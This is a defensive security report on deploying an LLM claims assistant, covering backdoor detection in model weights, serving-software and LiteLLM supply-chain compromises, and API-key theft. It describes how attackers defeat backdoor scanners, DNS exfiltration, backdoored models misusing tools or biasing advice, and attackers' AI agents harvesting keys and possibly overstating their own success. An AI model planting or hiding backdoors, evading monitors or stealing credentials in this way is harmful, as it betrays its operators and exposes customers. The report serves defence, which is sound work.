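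Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features. These methods are better for studying a known backdoor than for finding a new one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors whose triggers were already known. Features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and removing some of these features suppressed the hidden behaviour.

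Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied the tool to the difference between a 360-million-parameter model and its base. One feature responded only to triggered prompts and counted as active on 25% of them. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted the feature as active in only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that Kumar needed examples containing the trigger to identify the right feature.

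Even knowing a backdoor's bad behaviour may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to work backwards from the known behaviour to a trigger based on the input's meaning. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing it with clean fine-tunes

Khilar recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

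Khilar therefore also needs about six clean fine-tuned versions of the same base. For each token *k*, the method calculates

z(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / s(*k*)

where σ(*k*) is the suspect's score, and μ(*k*) and s(*k*) are the average and standard deviation among the clean models. The token with the highest z is the suspected piece of the trigger. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates.

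Khilar fixed the rules in advance and then tried the method on new triggers, first with ordinary backdoors and then with attackers who tried to avoid detection:

| What the attacker did | Models in which the top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers of the network unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data as a disguise | 10 of 12 |
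| Left the first thirteen layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Filled those thirteen layers with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

Two attacks always defeated the method: adding noise to the first thirteen layers and training the model against the score. Both left the backdoor working perfectly and required only knowledge of how the method works. The models in the last row still contained traces of the trigger, which ranked first in at least one part of each network, but the method reports only the highest score overall. Reporting several candidates might recover the trigger but could also produce more false alarms, which Khilar has not measured.

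None of the models in these tests had more than 500 million parameters, and their only task was to name capital cities. The insurer's model is probably hundreds of times larger. It is unknown whether the method would work on it, and evidence from adapters suggests that size matters.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises poisoned LoRAs, the most common kind of adapter, from 20 statistics about their weights. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 unseen adapters for each of three base models with 2 billion to 3 billion parameters. But it needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned training examples for each base model, and the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two triggers as those in the training set. The researchers also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the classifier.

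Lelle tested a similar idea on models of two sizes. Researchers often report such results as an AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.00 and random guessing scores 0.50. Lelle's weight-based detector scored 1.00 on adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 0.65 on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the random starting point of training changed the weights more than the poison did. The test on the larger model included only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough estimate. Even so, a company can't assume that a detector tuned on a small model will work on a large one.

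Lelle's other detector feeds an adapter many short phrases and looks for any that unexpectedly change its answers. It worked at both model sizes without adjustment. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters for the smaller model, with no false alarms. However, one of its two measures failed completely on a different trigger made from common English words.

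Pallakonda and colleagues' remaining method measures how far the weights moved from those of the base model. In the backdoored models, the largest shift was 2.2 times as large as in a clean fine-tuned model at 4 billion parameters, and 1.46 times at 8 billion. To get a clean model for comparison, the tester has to repeat the publisher's training without the poison. A hub might require publishers to supply the details needed for this, but a customer will seldom have them, and a dishonest publisher can give false ones.

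### What the undetectability theorems prove

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that no practical test of the weights can detect certain backdoors. Its clearest example is a simple model based on random Fourier features. The model passes its input through randomly chosen wave functions, then learns how to weight the results. The attacker tampers only with the random choice of functions and carries out the rest of the training normally.

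The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, which is roughly the problem of finding a hidden direction in noisy data. If that is true, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to every weight. No efficient algorithm can recover the trigger either, because trying the trigger on the model would reveal the backdoor.

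In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and Dunn (2026) built the attack with ordinary scientific software and found no difference between backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. This makes the threat more practical, but a few tests that failed to detect the backdoor can't confirm the theorem, which still depends on the assumption.

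None of this proves that a backdoor in a large language model is undetectable. Khilar reviews later work that extends the results to some image-recognition networks and, for one class of networks, even to a tester with unlimited computing power. All these proofs assume the attacker can construct the weights directly. Someone who can only slip bad examples into another company's training data has much less control, and Khilar cites an argument that a tester with the weights can always reconstruct a backdoor planted that way. A malicious publisher is more worrying because it can change the weights however it likes.

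If the hardness assumption holds, the theorems rule out a scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of network. A monitor could still block a malicious command, because the command has to leave the model before it can do any harm.

### What a pass or a warning is worth

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)¹³ chance of raising no alarms on 13 clean models, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 21%.

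Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 5% and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Nobody has measured the second number, and it surely differs between a famous company's releases and an unknown account's uploads. Using the scanner's detection rate of 36 in 41, a million models would divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 878 | 122 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
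| All | 50,828 | 949,172 | 1,000,000 |

Most warnings are false, since only 878 of the 50,828 flagged models (about 1.7%) have a backdoor. Among the models that pass, about 1 in 7,800 has one, which is roughly an eighth of the rate before testing.

The share of flagged models that have a backdoor depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be about 0.4% at a false-alarm rate of 21%, and nearly half at a rate of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1%, Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The share also depends on how common backdoors are among the scanned models. If one in 100 models from unknown accounts had a backdoor, about 15% of warnings would be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate.

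This scanner's warnings are easier to investigate than you might expect from the percentages, because each comes with a suspected trigger that an engineer can enter to see what the model does. An adapter classifier gives only a score, which leaves the engineer with little to check.

These calculations also assume that real attackers resemble the ones in the scanner's test, who did not try to evade detection. If attackers trained their models to get past the scanner every time, a pass would leave the risk almost unchanged, at about 1 in 950.

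For an official release from an established maker, the insurer should run the scanner once, if it supports the model, and then spend most of its effort monitoring tool calls. For an unofficial fine-tuned version, the insurer should also compare the model with its base, though using the official model instead is often less work. The insurer should record the tests, their settings and the hash of the exact copy tested, and describe the result as "no backdoor found" rather than "clean".

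## Securing the serving software and limiting what the model can reach

The insurer's tests found no backdoor, so its engineers install the model on the server that claims handlers will query. In the break-ins investigators have described at this stage of deployment, attackers got in through the software around the model rather than through the weights.

### What the insurer has to install and patch

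| Software | What it does | What a flaw could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | Loads the weights and produces answers | Every claim that passes through the model |
| Gateway, if there is one | Routes requests to different models and tracks spending | The keys it stores for those models |
| Python packages | Supply functions to the engine, gateway and application | All the permissions of the program that loads them |
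| Containers | Package a program with its libraries and partly isolate it | Old, unpatched libraries, or a way into neighbouring containers |
| Graphics drivers | Let the engine use the graphics processor | Control of the operating system, because part of the driver runs at its core |
| Management pages | Let staff add models, users and keys | The same powers as an administrator |

Serving software changes quickly. One update, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, included 584 changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. An insurer can't review that much code, so it depends on others to find flaws and must install fixes promptly.

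On 26 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in llama.cpp with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The fault was in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*). The component should check that incoming data fits the memory set aside for it, but it skipped the check when a request described an empty block of numbers. An attacker who could reach the component over a network could crash the server or run code on it without a password. The developers had released a fix two days earlier. A company whose model fits on one machine can leave the component off.

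A flaw in vLLM's support for the Nemotron-VL family of models let anyone exhaust a server's memory without logging in. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that it affected every version from 0.10.2 to 0.24. Such an attack stops the service but does not expose the claims.

Some vulnerabilities become public before a patch is available. LMCache is an add-on that lets vLLM reuse earlier calculations. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that an attacker could run code through LMCache without logging in if the operator had made its server reachable from other machines. Until a patch arrived, operators could protect themselves only by blocking that access or removing the add-on.

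### Model servers on the open internet

A new Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but it has no login, so someone who opens it to a colleague may open it to everyone. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 Ollama servers open to the internet. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs that outsiders had accessed them. On 1,817 servers, for example, the list of models included one fetched from a bare IP address. These traces show that a stranger could add models, but not that anyone could control the whole machine. Some may come from automated scans that went no further.

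Broader counts are much higher. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, reports that Censys, which scans the public internet and sells tools for finding exposed systems, counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. About 114,000 of them ran n8n, a workflow tool that stores passwords for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version number on most of these n8n servers, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw. Censys notes that exposure alone doesn't prove a server is vulnerable, since some may have a strong login and current software.

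### Two supply-chain attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. Attackers got malware into its official releases twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their code whenever they built a release. They had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so their build system ran a copy that attackers had tampered with. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every build step shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe the altered scanner read those credentials.

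On 24 March the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public site for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they were live from 10:39 UTC. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the gateway's code. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that 1.82.8 was worse because installing it was enough to set off the malware.

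The malware searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, which manages groups of containers. It also read environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), where many companies keep their API keys. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's.

The attackers' malware was discovered because a bug made it launch endless copies of itself and crash the machines it was on (Trend Micro, 2026). Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

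The maintainers say PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that they were online for at least two hours. The maintainers' account gives no download count. Sonatype put the package's normal traffic at three million downloads a day, or about 83,000 in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours. The real number was probably lower because many installations request a fixed older version, which is why LiteLLM's official container image was safe.

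Afterwards the company isolated its build steps and started replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones and signing its container images. In October its release system built and signed a malicious version.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this second attack to a file that someone at the company accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff soon removed it and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. The agents there accessed GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code, with a token belonging to the owner of the whole account. They only needed to propose code changes, but the token allowed the attacker to change any of the company's repositories.

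The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token could have been used to remove the rule anyway.

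LiteLLM 1.107.0 was released on 21 October and stayed on PyPI for under two hours. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. It stole more than the March version did. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists among the stolen data passwords saved in browsers, the provider keys in the gateway's own database and the temporary credentials that cloud servers issue to programs running on them.

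*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Checking the signature would not have protected customers in October, because the official system had signed the release. Using the container image wouldn't have either, since the attacker replaced the images behind common labels such as "latest". Both times, customers who had pinned an earlier version and didn't update that day were safe.

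### Break-ins through gateways and related software

Intruders also attack gateways that run genuine releases. Microsoft (2026) described one such intrusion in August, and two intrusions into other kinds of AI software.

The attackers probably entered the gateway, which ran LiteLLM, by combining two known flaws. LiteLLM lets users test the settings for a new tool before saving them, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained. The test should have required a login, but a flaw in another package made it possible to bypass the login. The attackers then read the gateway's environment variables, which contained model providers' keys and the address and password of the gateway's database. They used the address and password to copy the tables of models and customer keys. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks and added their own SSH key so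 they could return.

The second intrusion was at a company running RAGFlow, which finds relevant documents for a model to read. The attackers changed RAGFlow's startup files so that it sent them a copy of every provider key entered later. Replacing the stolen keys without cleaning the server would have given the attackers the new ones too.

The third target ran Kestra, a tool for automating workflows. A flaw let the intruders skip the login and submit their own workflow, which ran commands on the server. The Kestra container had access to the socket that controls all the containers on the machine, so the intruders could read the other containers' environment variables.

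Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's decoy servers. Some attackers used a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway connects to outside tools. CyberExperts (2026) explains that when a caller's key failed the check, the gateway could treat the caller as an unrestricted user instead of refusing the request. Version 1.84.0 fixed this flaw. Other attackers already had code running on the gateway and took the master key from its memory. Moving a key out of a settings file therefore does little to protect it from an intruder who can run code in the program that uses it.

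Companies that use only commercial APIs often run the same gateways. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported two more LiteLLM flaws in October and noted that businesses commonly use it to reach OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet in February and found that 294 accepted the default master key. An API customer may have more to lose from such a break-in, because its gateway holds provider keys that thieves can use or resell. If the insurer puts a gateway in front of one local model, that gateway needs no provider keys.

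A server's cloud permissions can be as valuable to an attacker as keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in June the security company Darktrace found a cryptocurrency miner on a LiteLLM server that also had permission to use Amazon Bedrock. As far as Darktrace could confirm, the attackers used only the server's processor.

Delaying updates helps avoid malicious releases, but it also leaves more time for attacks like those on the gateway. Rapid7 found that attackers exploit serious flaws within three days on average. The three malicious versions of LiteLLM were each on PyPI for less than a day, so a one-day wait would have avoided them all and still left time to install most urgent fixes before attacks began. The insurer could wait a day before installing security fixes and a week or two before installing routine updates. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the insurer should take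 the affected program off the network while it waits to install the fix.

### Limiting what an intruder or a backdoored model can do

The insurer will miss some flaws, and its tests may have missed a backdoor. The measures below reduce the damage in either case, though most of them make the assistant a little less convenient.

The engine should accept connections only from the application, and the management pages only from the administrators' network. This keeps out strangers who find servers by scanning the internet, but administrators have to connect through the company's private network, which slows them down when something breaks at night. vLLM's API key doesn't protect all its endpoints, so the engineers should put a small proxy in front that forwards only the type of request the assistant makes.

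Each part of the system should run under its own account. At the insurer, that means separate accounts for the engine, the application, database lookups and sending mail. No account should be able to read another's files or reach the socket that controls the containers. A malicious package in the engine then cannot simply read the mail password. Setting this up takes engineers' time, and faults become harder to trace because each request crosses more boundaries.

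The engine and the application that handles the model's text should hold no long-lived secrets. The lookup service can keep the database login and accept only a claim number, so the application never sees the password. If a program needs a credential, it should get one that expires within the hour. Most one-hour credentials stolen through LiteLLM in October would have expired before the attacker was seen testing logins, although malware that is still running can collect new ones. Short-lived credentials also require another service that has to stay up, because the assistant stops working if it can't renew them.

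Cloud servers usually give temporary credentials to any program that requests them from a fixed internal address. Microsoft warns that a request from a compromised package looks like routine traffic. If the insurer rents its server, it should also block the engine from that address and give the server's cloud account only the permissions it needs.

Outgoing connections should be blocked unless they are on an approved list. This limits both theft and the downloading of further malware. The attackers in Microsoft's LiteLLM case tried three download tools in turn, so blocking one tool would have achieved little. The insurer's engine only answers requests, so it needs no outgoing connections. The application needs to reach the engine, the lookup service and the mail service. The restriction also means that software updates, like models, have to come through the internal store, and engineers have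 to ask before adding an outside service.

The list has to cover name lookups too. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address on a name server, and the request can pass through several servers to one run by the site's owner. An attacker who runs that last server can receive a short piece of stolen data in the name being looked up, even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow. Microsoft saw intruders send signals this way. On Wiz's decoy servers, attackers got AI agents to look up names that contained the server's address, so the attackers could see that the agent had followed their instructions. A paper that JFrog published in October 2026 is further evidence that a sandbox with any open outbound path can leak. The insurer can give the engine and the application a fixed list of internal names and refuse all other lookups, but somebody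 then has to update the list whenever a server moves.

None of this stops a backdoored model from misusing the tools it is allowed to use, so those tools should be narrow. The lookup service returns only the claim that the handler has open. The mail service takes the recipient from the customer's policy and removes any link that doesn't lead to the insurer's own site. The application enforces both rules in ordinary code, so nothing the model writes can change them. These limits also prevent the assistant from comparing similar claims or writing to a garage that isn't on file, so handlers have to do that work themselves.

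A person should approve anything that is hard to undo, such as an email or a payment. The approval screen has to show the actual message and recipient the application is about to use, because a backdoored model may leave the harmful part out of its summary. If handlers send 300 emails a day and spend 20 seconds approving each, this takes 100 minutes of staff time a day. People also get used to pressing "yes" when they are asked often. The insurer should therefore ask for approval only where a mistake would matter, and let a monitor like the one in the SilentCall study check the other calls.

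Logs should go immediately to a separate machine where the assistant's accounts can add entries but not change or delete them. The logs should record the text that reached the model, every tool call and any new program that starts on the server. Wiz recommends an alert when an AI server opens a command shell, which the insurer's engine doesn't normally need to do. Logs let investigators see which claims a thief read, though they don't prevent the theft. They also hold copies of customers' claims, so the insurer has to delete old entries and restrict who can read the rest.

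### The insurer's assistant before and after

Suppose the first version of the assistant ran any database query the model wrote and sent email to any address the model supplied. The application kept the database and email passwords in its environment variables and could connect to any website.

| Attempt | First version | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests other customers' records | The application returns any record in the policy database. | The lookup service returns only the open claim. |
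| The model emails a claim file to a thief | The email goes out, and the handler may never know. | The mail service has no way to use the thief's address. |
| The model sends a customer false bank details for a payment | The email goes out from an address the customer trusts. | The email goes out only if the handler overlooks the details. |
| A malicious package in the application looks for passwords | It finds the database and mail passwords. | It finds a credential that expires within the hour and the claims now in use. |
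| The same package sends out what it found | It can use any website or name lookup. | The firewall and the fixed list of names block it. |
| An intruder deletes the record of the attack | The logs on the application's machine disappear. | Entries already sent to the other machine remain. |
| The model advises rejecting a valid claim | The handler may follow the advice. | The handler may follow the advice. |

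The narrow tools reduce exposure the most. In the first version, one trigger in one claim could have exposed every policyholder. With the narrow tools, the model can use only the current claim and whatever the handler types.

An intruder who takes over the lookup service would still have the database password. That service is a small program with one job, so the engineers can read all of its code and it needs few outside packages. Its database account should be able to read the claims tables and nothing else, and a limit on lookups per minute would slow an attempt to copy them all.

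The model can still give bad advice, because its job requires it to read claims and comment on them. A backdoor that made it recommend rejecting valid claims from customers with a particular employer would work without any tools or network connection. The insurer could find it only by having people decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's advice, then looking for groups of customers for whom those decisions differ from the advice.

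## Preventing and containing the theft of API keys

The insurer's claims assistant runs on its own server, but suppose another department still uses a commercial model through an API. A thief who copies the API key from a settings file can use that model without accessing the insurer's network again. Researchers use the term LLMjacking for running models with stolen access at the owner's expense. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024.

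### From a leak to a working key

Keys often leak because someone put them where it was convenient. A developer may type a key into a program to test it and then publish the code, or copy a whole project folder into a container image, including the settings file that holds the key. If a phone app or web page calls the model directly, it has to contain the key, and anyone who inspects its code can read the key. A thief who breaks into a gateway may get several providers' keys at once. Deleting a key from the code afterwards doesn't help because, as Heaton (2026) points out in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, copies remain in the code's history and with anyone who has already taken it.

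An old API key can also gain access to new services. Google used to treat some keys as little more than project labels, and developers put them on public web pages. According to Tom's Hardware, those keys can start to work for Google's Gemini models when someone turns on Gemini in the same project.

Some thieves trick people into handing over access. Heaton describes a fake web page for an AI users' group that sent staff to a provider's real site and asked them to copy a block of technical text from there into the fake page. The text contained a live login token, so the attackers did not need a password or the code from the person's phone.

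In autumn 2026 Amazon got an unusually direct look at how thieves search for keys. Its security chief, CJ Moses, reported on 13 November that AI agents had sent requests to Amazon's decoy servers between 3 October and 5 November. The decoys looked like servers offering a language model, and the agents used them as one. Each request contained the agent's instructions, earlier actions and findings so far, much as the insurer's assistant resends the conversation each time. The agents ran on ARTEX, the open-source attack tool that also produced the fake Llama model later in November.

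Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) details Amazon's account. In the main campaign, the agents looked for gateways and AI applications on the open internet, took the provider keys stored inside, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. They found targets through internet scanning services, GitHub, software packages, container images and Telegram channels. They used ordinary methods, such as claiming unfinished installations, trying default passwords or reading keys left in a website's JavaScript.

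The attackers' agents graded what they found on three levels. Level 1 was a lead, level 2 was a key that worked in a request, and level 3 was a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance they could spend. *Pirater pour survivre* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the attackers then ran their agents on the stolen keys, which helped run later thefts.

Amazon found work against "hundreds of targets" in these notes, but those targets weren't necessarily compromised. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the evidence comes from decoys rather than investigations at companies that lost keys. The agents also wrote the notes themselves and could have overstated their success.

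Thieves test a key before they use or sell it. In *Beyond valid credentials*, McCloskey (2026) of the monitoring company Datadog examined tools that test keys for Amazon Bedrock. Two platforms for collecting credentials first looked up the Amazon account a key belonged to, then listed the available models and tried several of Anthropic's. Some tools send a one-word message and limit the answer to four tokens, which costs almost nothing. Two separate scripts worked through lists of stolen credentials, tried each one in several of Amazon's regions and saved those that worked. The tools don't all use the same Bedrock command to run a model, so McCloskey advises defenders to monitor both `Converse` and `InvokeModel`.

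This testing can begin within seconds of a theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that offered files of fake AWS credentials. Over six days, machines rented from Google took more than 50 sets of credentials. The thieves requested the settings files of AI tools such as Claude Desktop and Cursor by name, and disguised their requests as visits from well-known AI companies' web crawlers.

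On 29 August one machine took 17 sets of decoy credentials and used them within ten seconds, making 19 requests to the cheapest text model on Bedrock. On 3 September another machine tried a stolen decoy credential on the same model, again after ten seconds. Amazon refused all the requests because the credentials had no permissions. Two timed thefts are a small sample, and hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether one person controlled all the machines.

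Other decoys have attracted equally fast attempts. In a Stony Brook University study that Heaton summarises, researchers hid working keys in 300 decoy container images on eight public registries. A bot tested one of the AWS keys 7.86 seconds after publication. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent on an Amazon decoy found the tool that returned cloud credentials and tested the credentials within ten seconds.

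A normal bill in the week after a leak does not prove that nobody has the key, because thieves do not always use a stolen key at once. The OpenAI keys in the Stony Brook study lay unused for weeks before someone spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think that thieves had checked the keys, resold them and held them until a buyer needed them.

### Who buys stolen access

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on investigations by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident response business, Mandiant. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's main figures. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.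 Companies call in incident responders for serious incidents, so these figures don't represent the average stolen key.

Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in while others sell the access. The sellers run what Google calls "LLM mixers", gateways that pool stolen keys and use them to forward customers' requests. One seller, Jet Night, offers an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. It has admitted to outages, which Google thinks happen when victims notice and cancel their keys. Techzine describes an earlier operation in which one group scanned for exposed AI servers and others tested and sold the access. Decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions from that operation between December 2025 and January 2026.

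Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours in one case, and that a resale service left one company with nearly $1 million in costs. Heaton connects both figures with Jet Night. If they describe the same incident, and the whole sum built up in those eight hours, the rates were roughly:

$1,000,000 / 500,000 calls = $2 a call

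$1,000,000 / 8 hours = $125,000 an hour

The published accounts don't fully establish either condition, so the hourly figure is best read as a bad case. Two dollars is expensive for one call, but a call can cost that much when an agent sends a long document or conversation each time. At that price, a $60 monthly subscription would cover 30 calls. Jet Night would have needed almost 17,000 of those subscriptions to pay for what one victim was charged, so the business works only with stolen keys.

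### What the thief can reach

A model provider's API key mainly lets a thief spend the owner's money. The thief also uses up the account's quota, the amount of work the provider will do for that customer in a given period, so the owner's requests may start to fail. Depending on the provider and the key's permissions, the thief may also be able to fetch uploaded files, saved conversations or stored results. The key alone does not give access to the insurer's database or servers.

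A stolen cloud credential with broad permissions can expose any servers, backups and customer records in the same account. In one attack that Sysdig investigated, the intruder found AWS credentials in a public storage folder and used them to gain wider permissions. The intruder then moved through 19 identities in the account, ran models on Bedrock and started machines with graphics processors to train models. In hrbrmstr's study, a second group of thieves ignored the AI models and checked how many emails and text messages they could send with the stolen credentials.

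Amazon also issues API keys for Bedrock. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* notes that these keys work only with that service, so losing one is much less serious than losing an administrator's credential.

A thief with enough permissions can create new keys and no longer need the original. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a group that tried to create extra keys and turn on more AI services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts to get around usage limits, and watched the victim's billing page to track spending.

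Sugue reports that in several of Google's cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services that the thieves used. A company that runs open weights on rented cloud servers can therefore receive a large bill for commercial models it has never used.

Many leaked cloud keys keep working for years. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes an August 2026 test of 10,616 leaked keys, all of which had worked when the company's scanners first found them. In the test, 88% still worked, and the median working key was five years old. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of a company's account. The Next Web reports that Amazon restricts keys it recognises as leaked, but the restrictions still allow many damaging actions.

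The ARTEX agents treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as low-value, perhaps because they expected other thieves to have used them already. Many old keys still work, however, so their owners are still at risk.

### How detection time and caps change the bill

A spending cap limits what a thief can spend with a stolen API key to the amount left under the cap, plus any charges made before the provider enforces it. Without a cap, the loss is the thief's hourly spending multiplied by the number of hours until the key stops working.

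The table uses three rates. The lowest comes from a small company whose stolen Gemini key ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware reported. The company normally spent about $180 a month. The middle rate is $100,000 a day, and the highest, the bad case, is $125,000 an hour. The last two rows assume that nobody notices before the cap takes effect.

| What stops the thief | About $1,700 an hour | About $4,200 an hour | $125,000 an hour |
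|---|---|---|---|
| Owner cancels the key after 10 minutes | $290 | $690 | $20,800 |
| Owner cancels it after 1 hour | $1,700 | $4,200 | $125,000 |
| Owner cancels it after 8 hours | $13,700 | $33,300 | $1,000,000 |
| Owner cancels it after a weekend (62 hours) | $106,000 | $258,000 | $7,750,000 |
| $2,000 cap that works immediately | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 cap that works 10 minutes late | $2,290 | $2,690 | $22,800 |

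No victim has reported a loss as large as the $7.75 million in the table, and an account's quota would probably stop the thief sooner. But at the highest rate, a thief would spend $2,000 in 58 seconds, faster than almost anyone could respond to an alert. The provider has to stop the spending automatically, and a delay of a few minutes in enforcing a spending cap can cost far more than the cap.

A spending cap does not always stop charges at the stated limit. Tom's Hardware reported that one Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget woke up to a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker sent 60,000 requests and exceeded a $1,400 spending cap. Another customer said that a $44,000 bill grew to $128,000 after they had paused the API, which suggests that some charges appear well after the use that caused them. Both reports come from the customers themselves, and Google may have changed its limits since.

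It is hard to establish which major providers now enforce a strict spending cap. The cases at Google are discouraging. In the Stony Brook study, thieves emptied an OpenAI balance and the loss seems to have ended there, so prepaid credit may work well if automatic top-ups are off. These examples don't show how limits at Anthropic or Amazon would perform in a fast attack. The owner of the small company with the stolen Gemini key was told that the charges would probably stand, so customers should not count on a refund.

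The insurer can cheaply test how quickly its own provider enforces a spending cap. An engineer sets a $5 cap on a separate account, sends requests that cost about $1 a minute until they fail, and checks the bill the next day. If the bill is $12, the cap took effect about seven minutes late.

### The controls, in order

The first step is to keep the provider's key off users' computers and phones and out of web pages. Users should log in to the insurer's own server, which checks who they are, adds the key and forwards the request to the provider. If someone's login leaks, the insurer can block it without interrupting other users.

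The server should get the key from a secrets manager, a service that releases secrets only to approved programs, rather than from a file stored alongside the website's files. Developers' laptops need similar care because thieves know where coding tools store keys.

Next, the insurer should replace fixed keys with temporary credentials where it can, as it has done for the claims assistant. Bedrock offers both long-term and short-term keys, and AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* gives guidance on choosing and monitoring them. Short-term keys last at most 12 hours, according to Trend Micro, which warns that long-term keys have turned up in public code.

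Expiry protects well against old leaks and slow resale. The OpenAI keys that lay unused for weeks would have been worthless to their eventual buyer if they had expired after 12 hours. But it does much less against a thief who starts using a key within ten seconds, because 12 hours at $125,000 an hour comes to $1.5 million.

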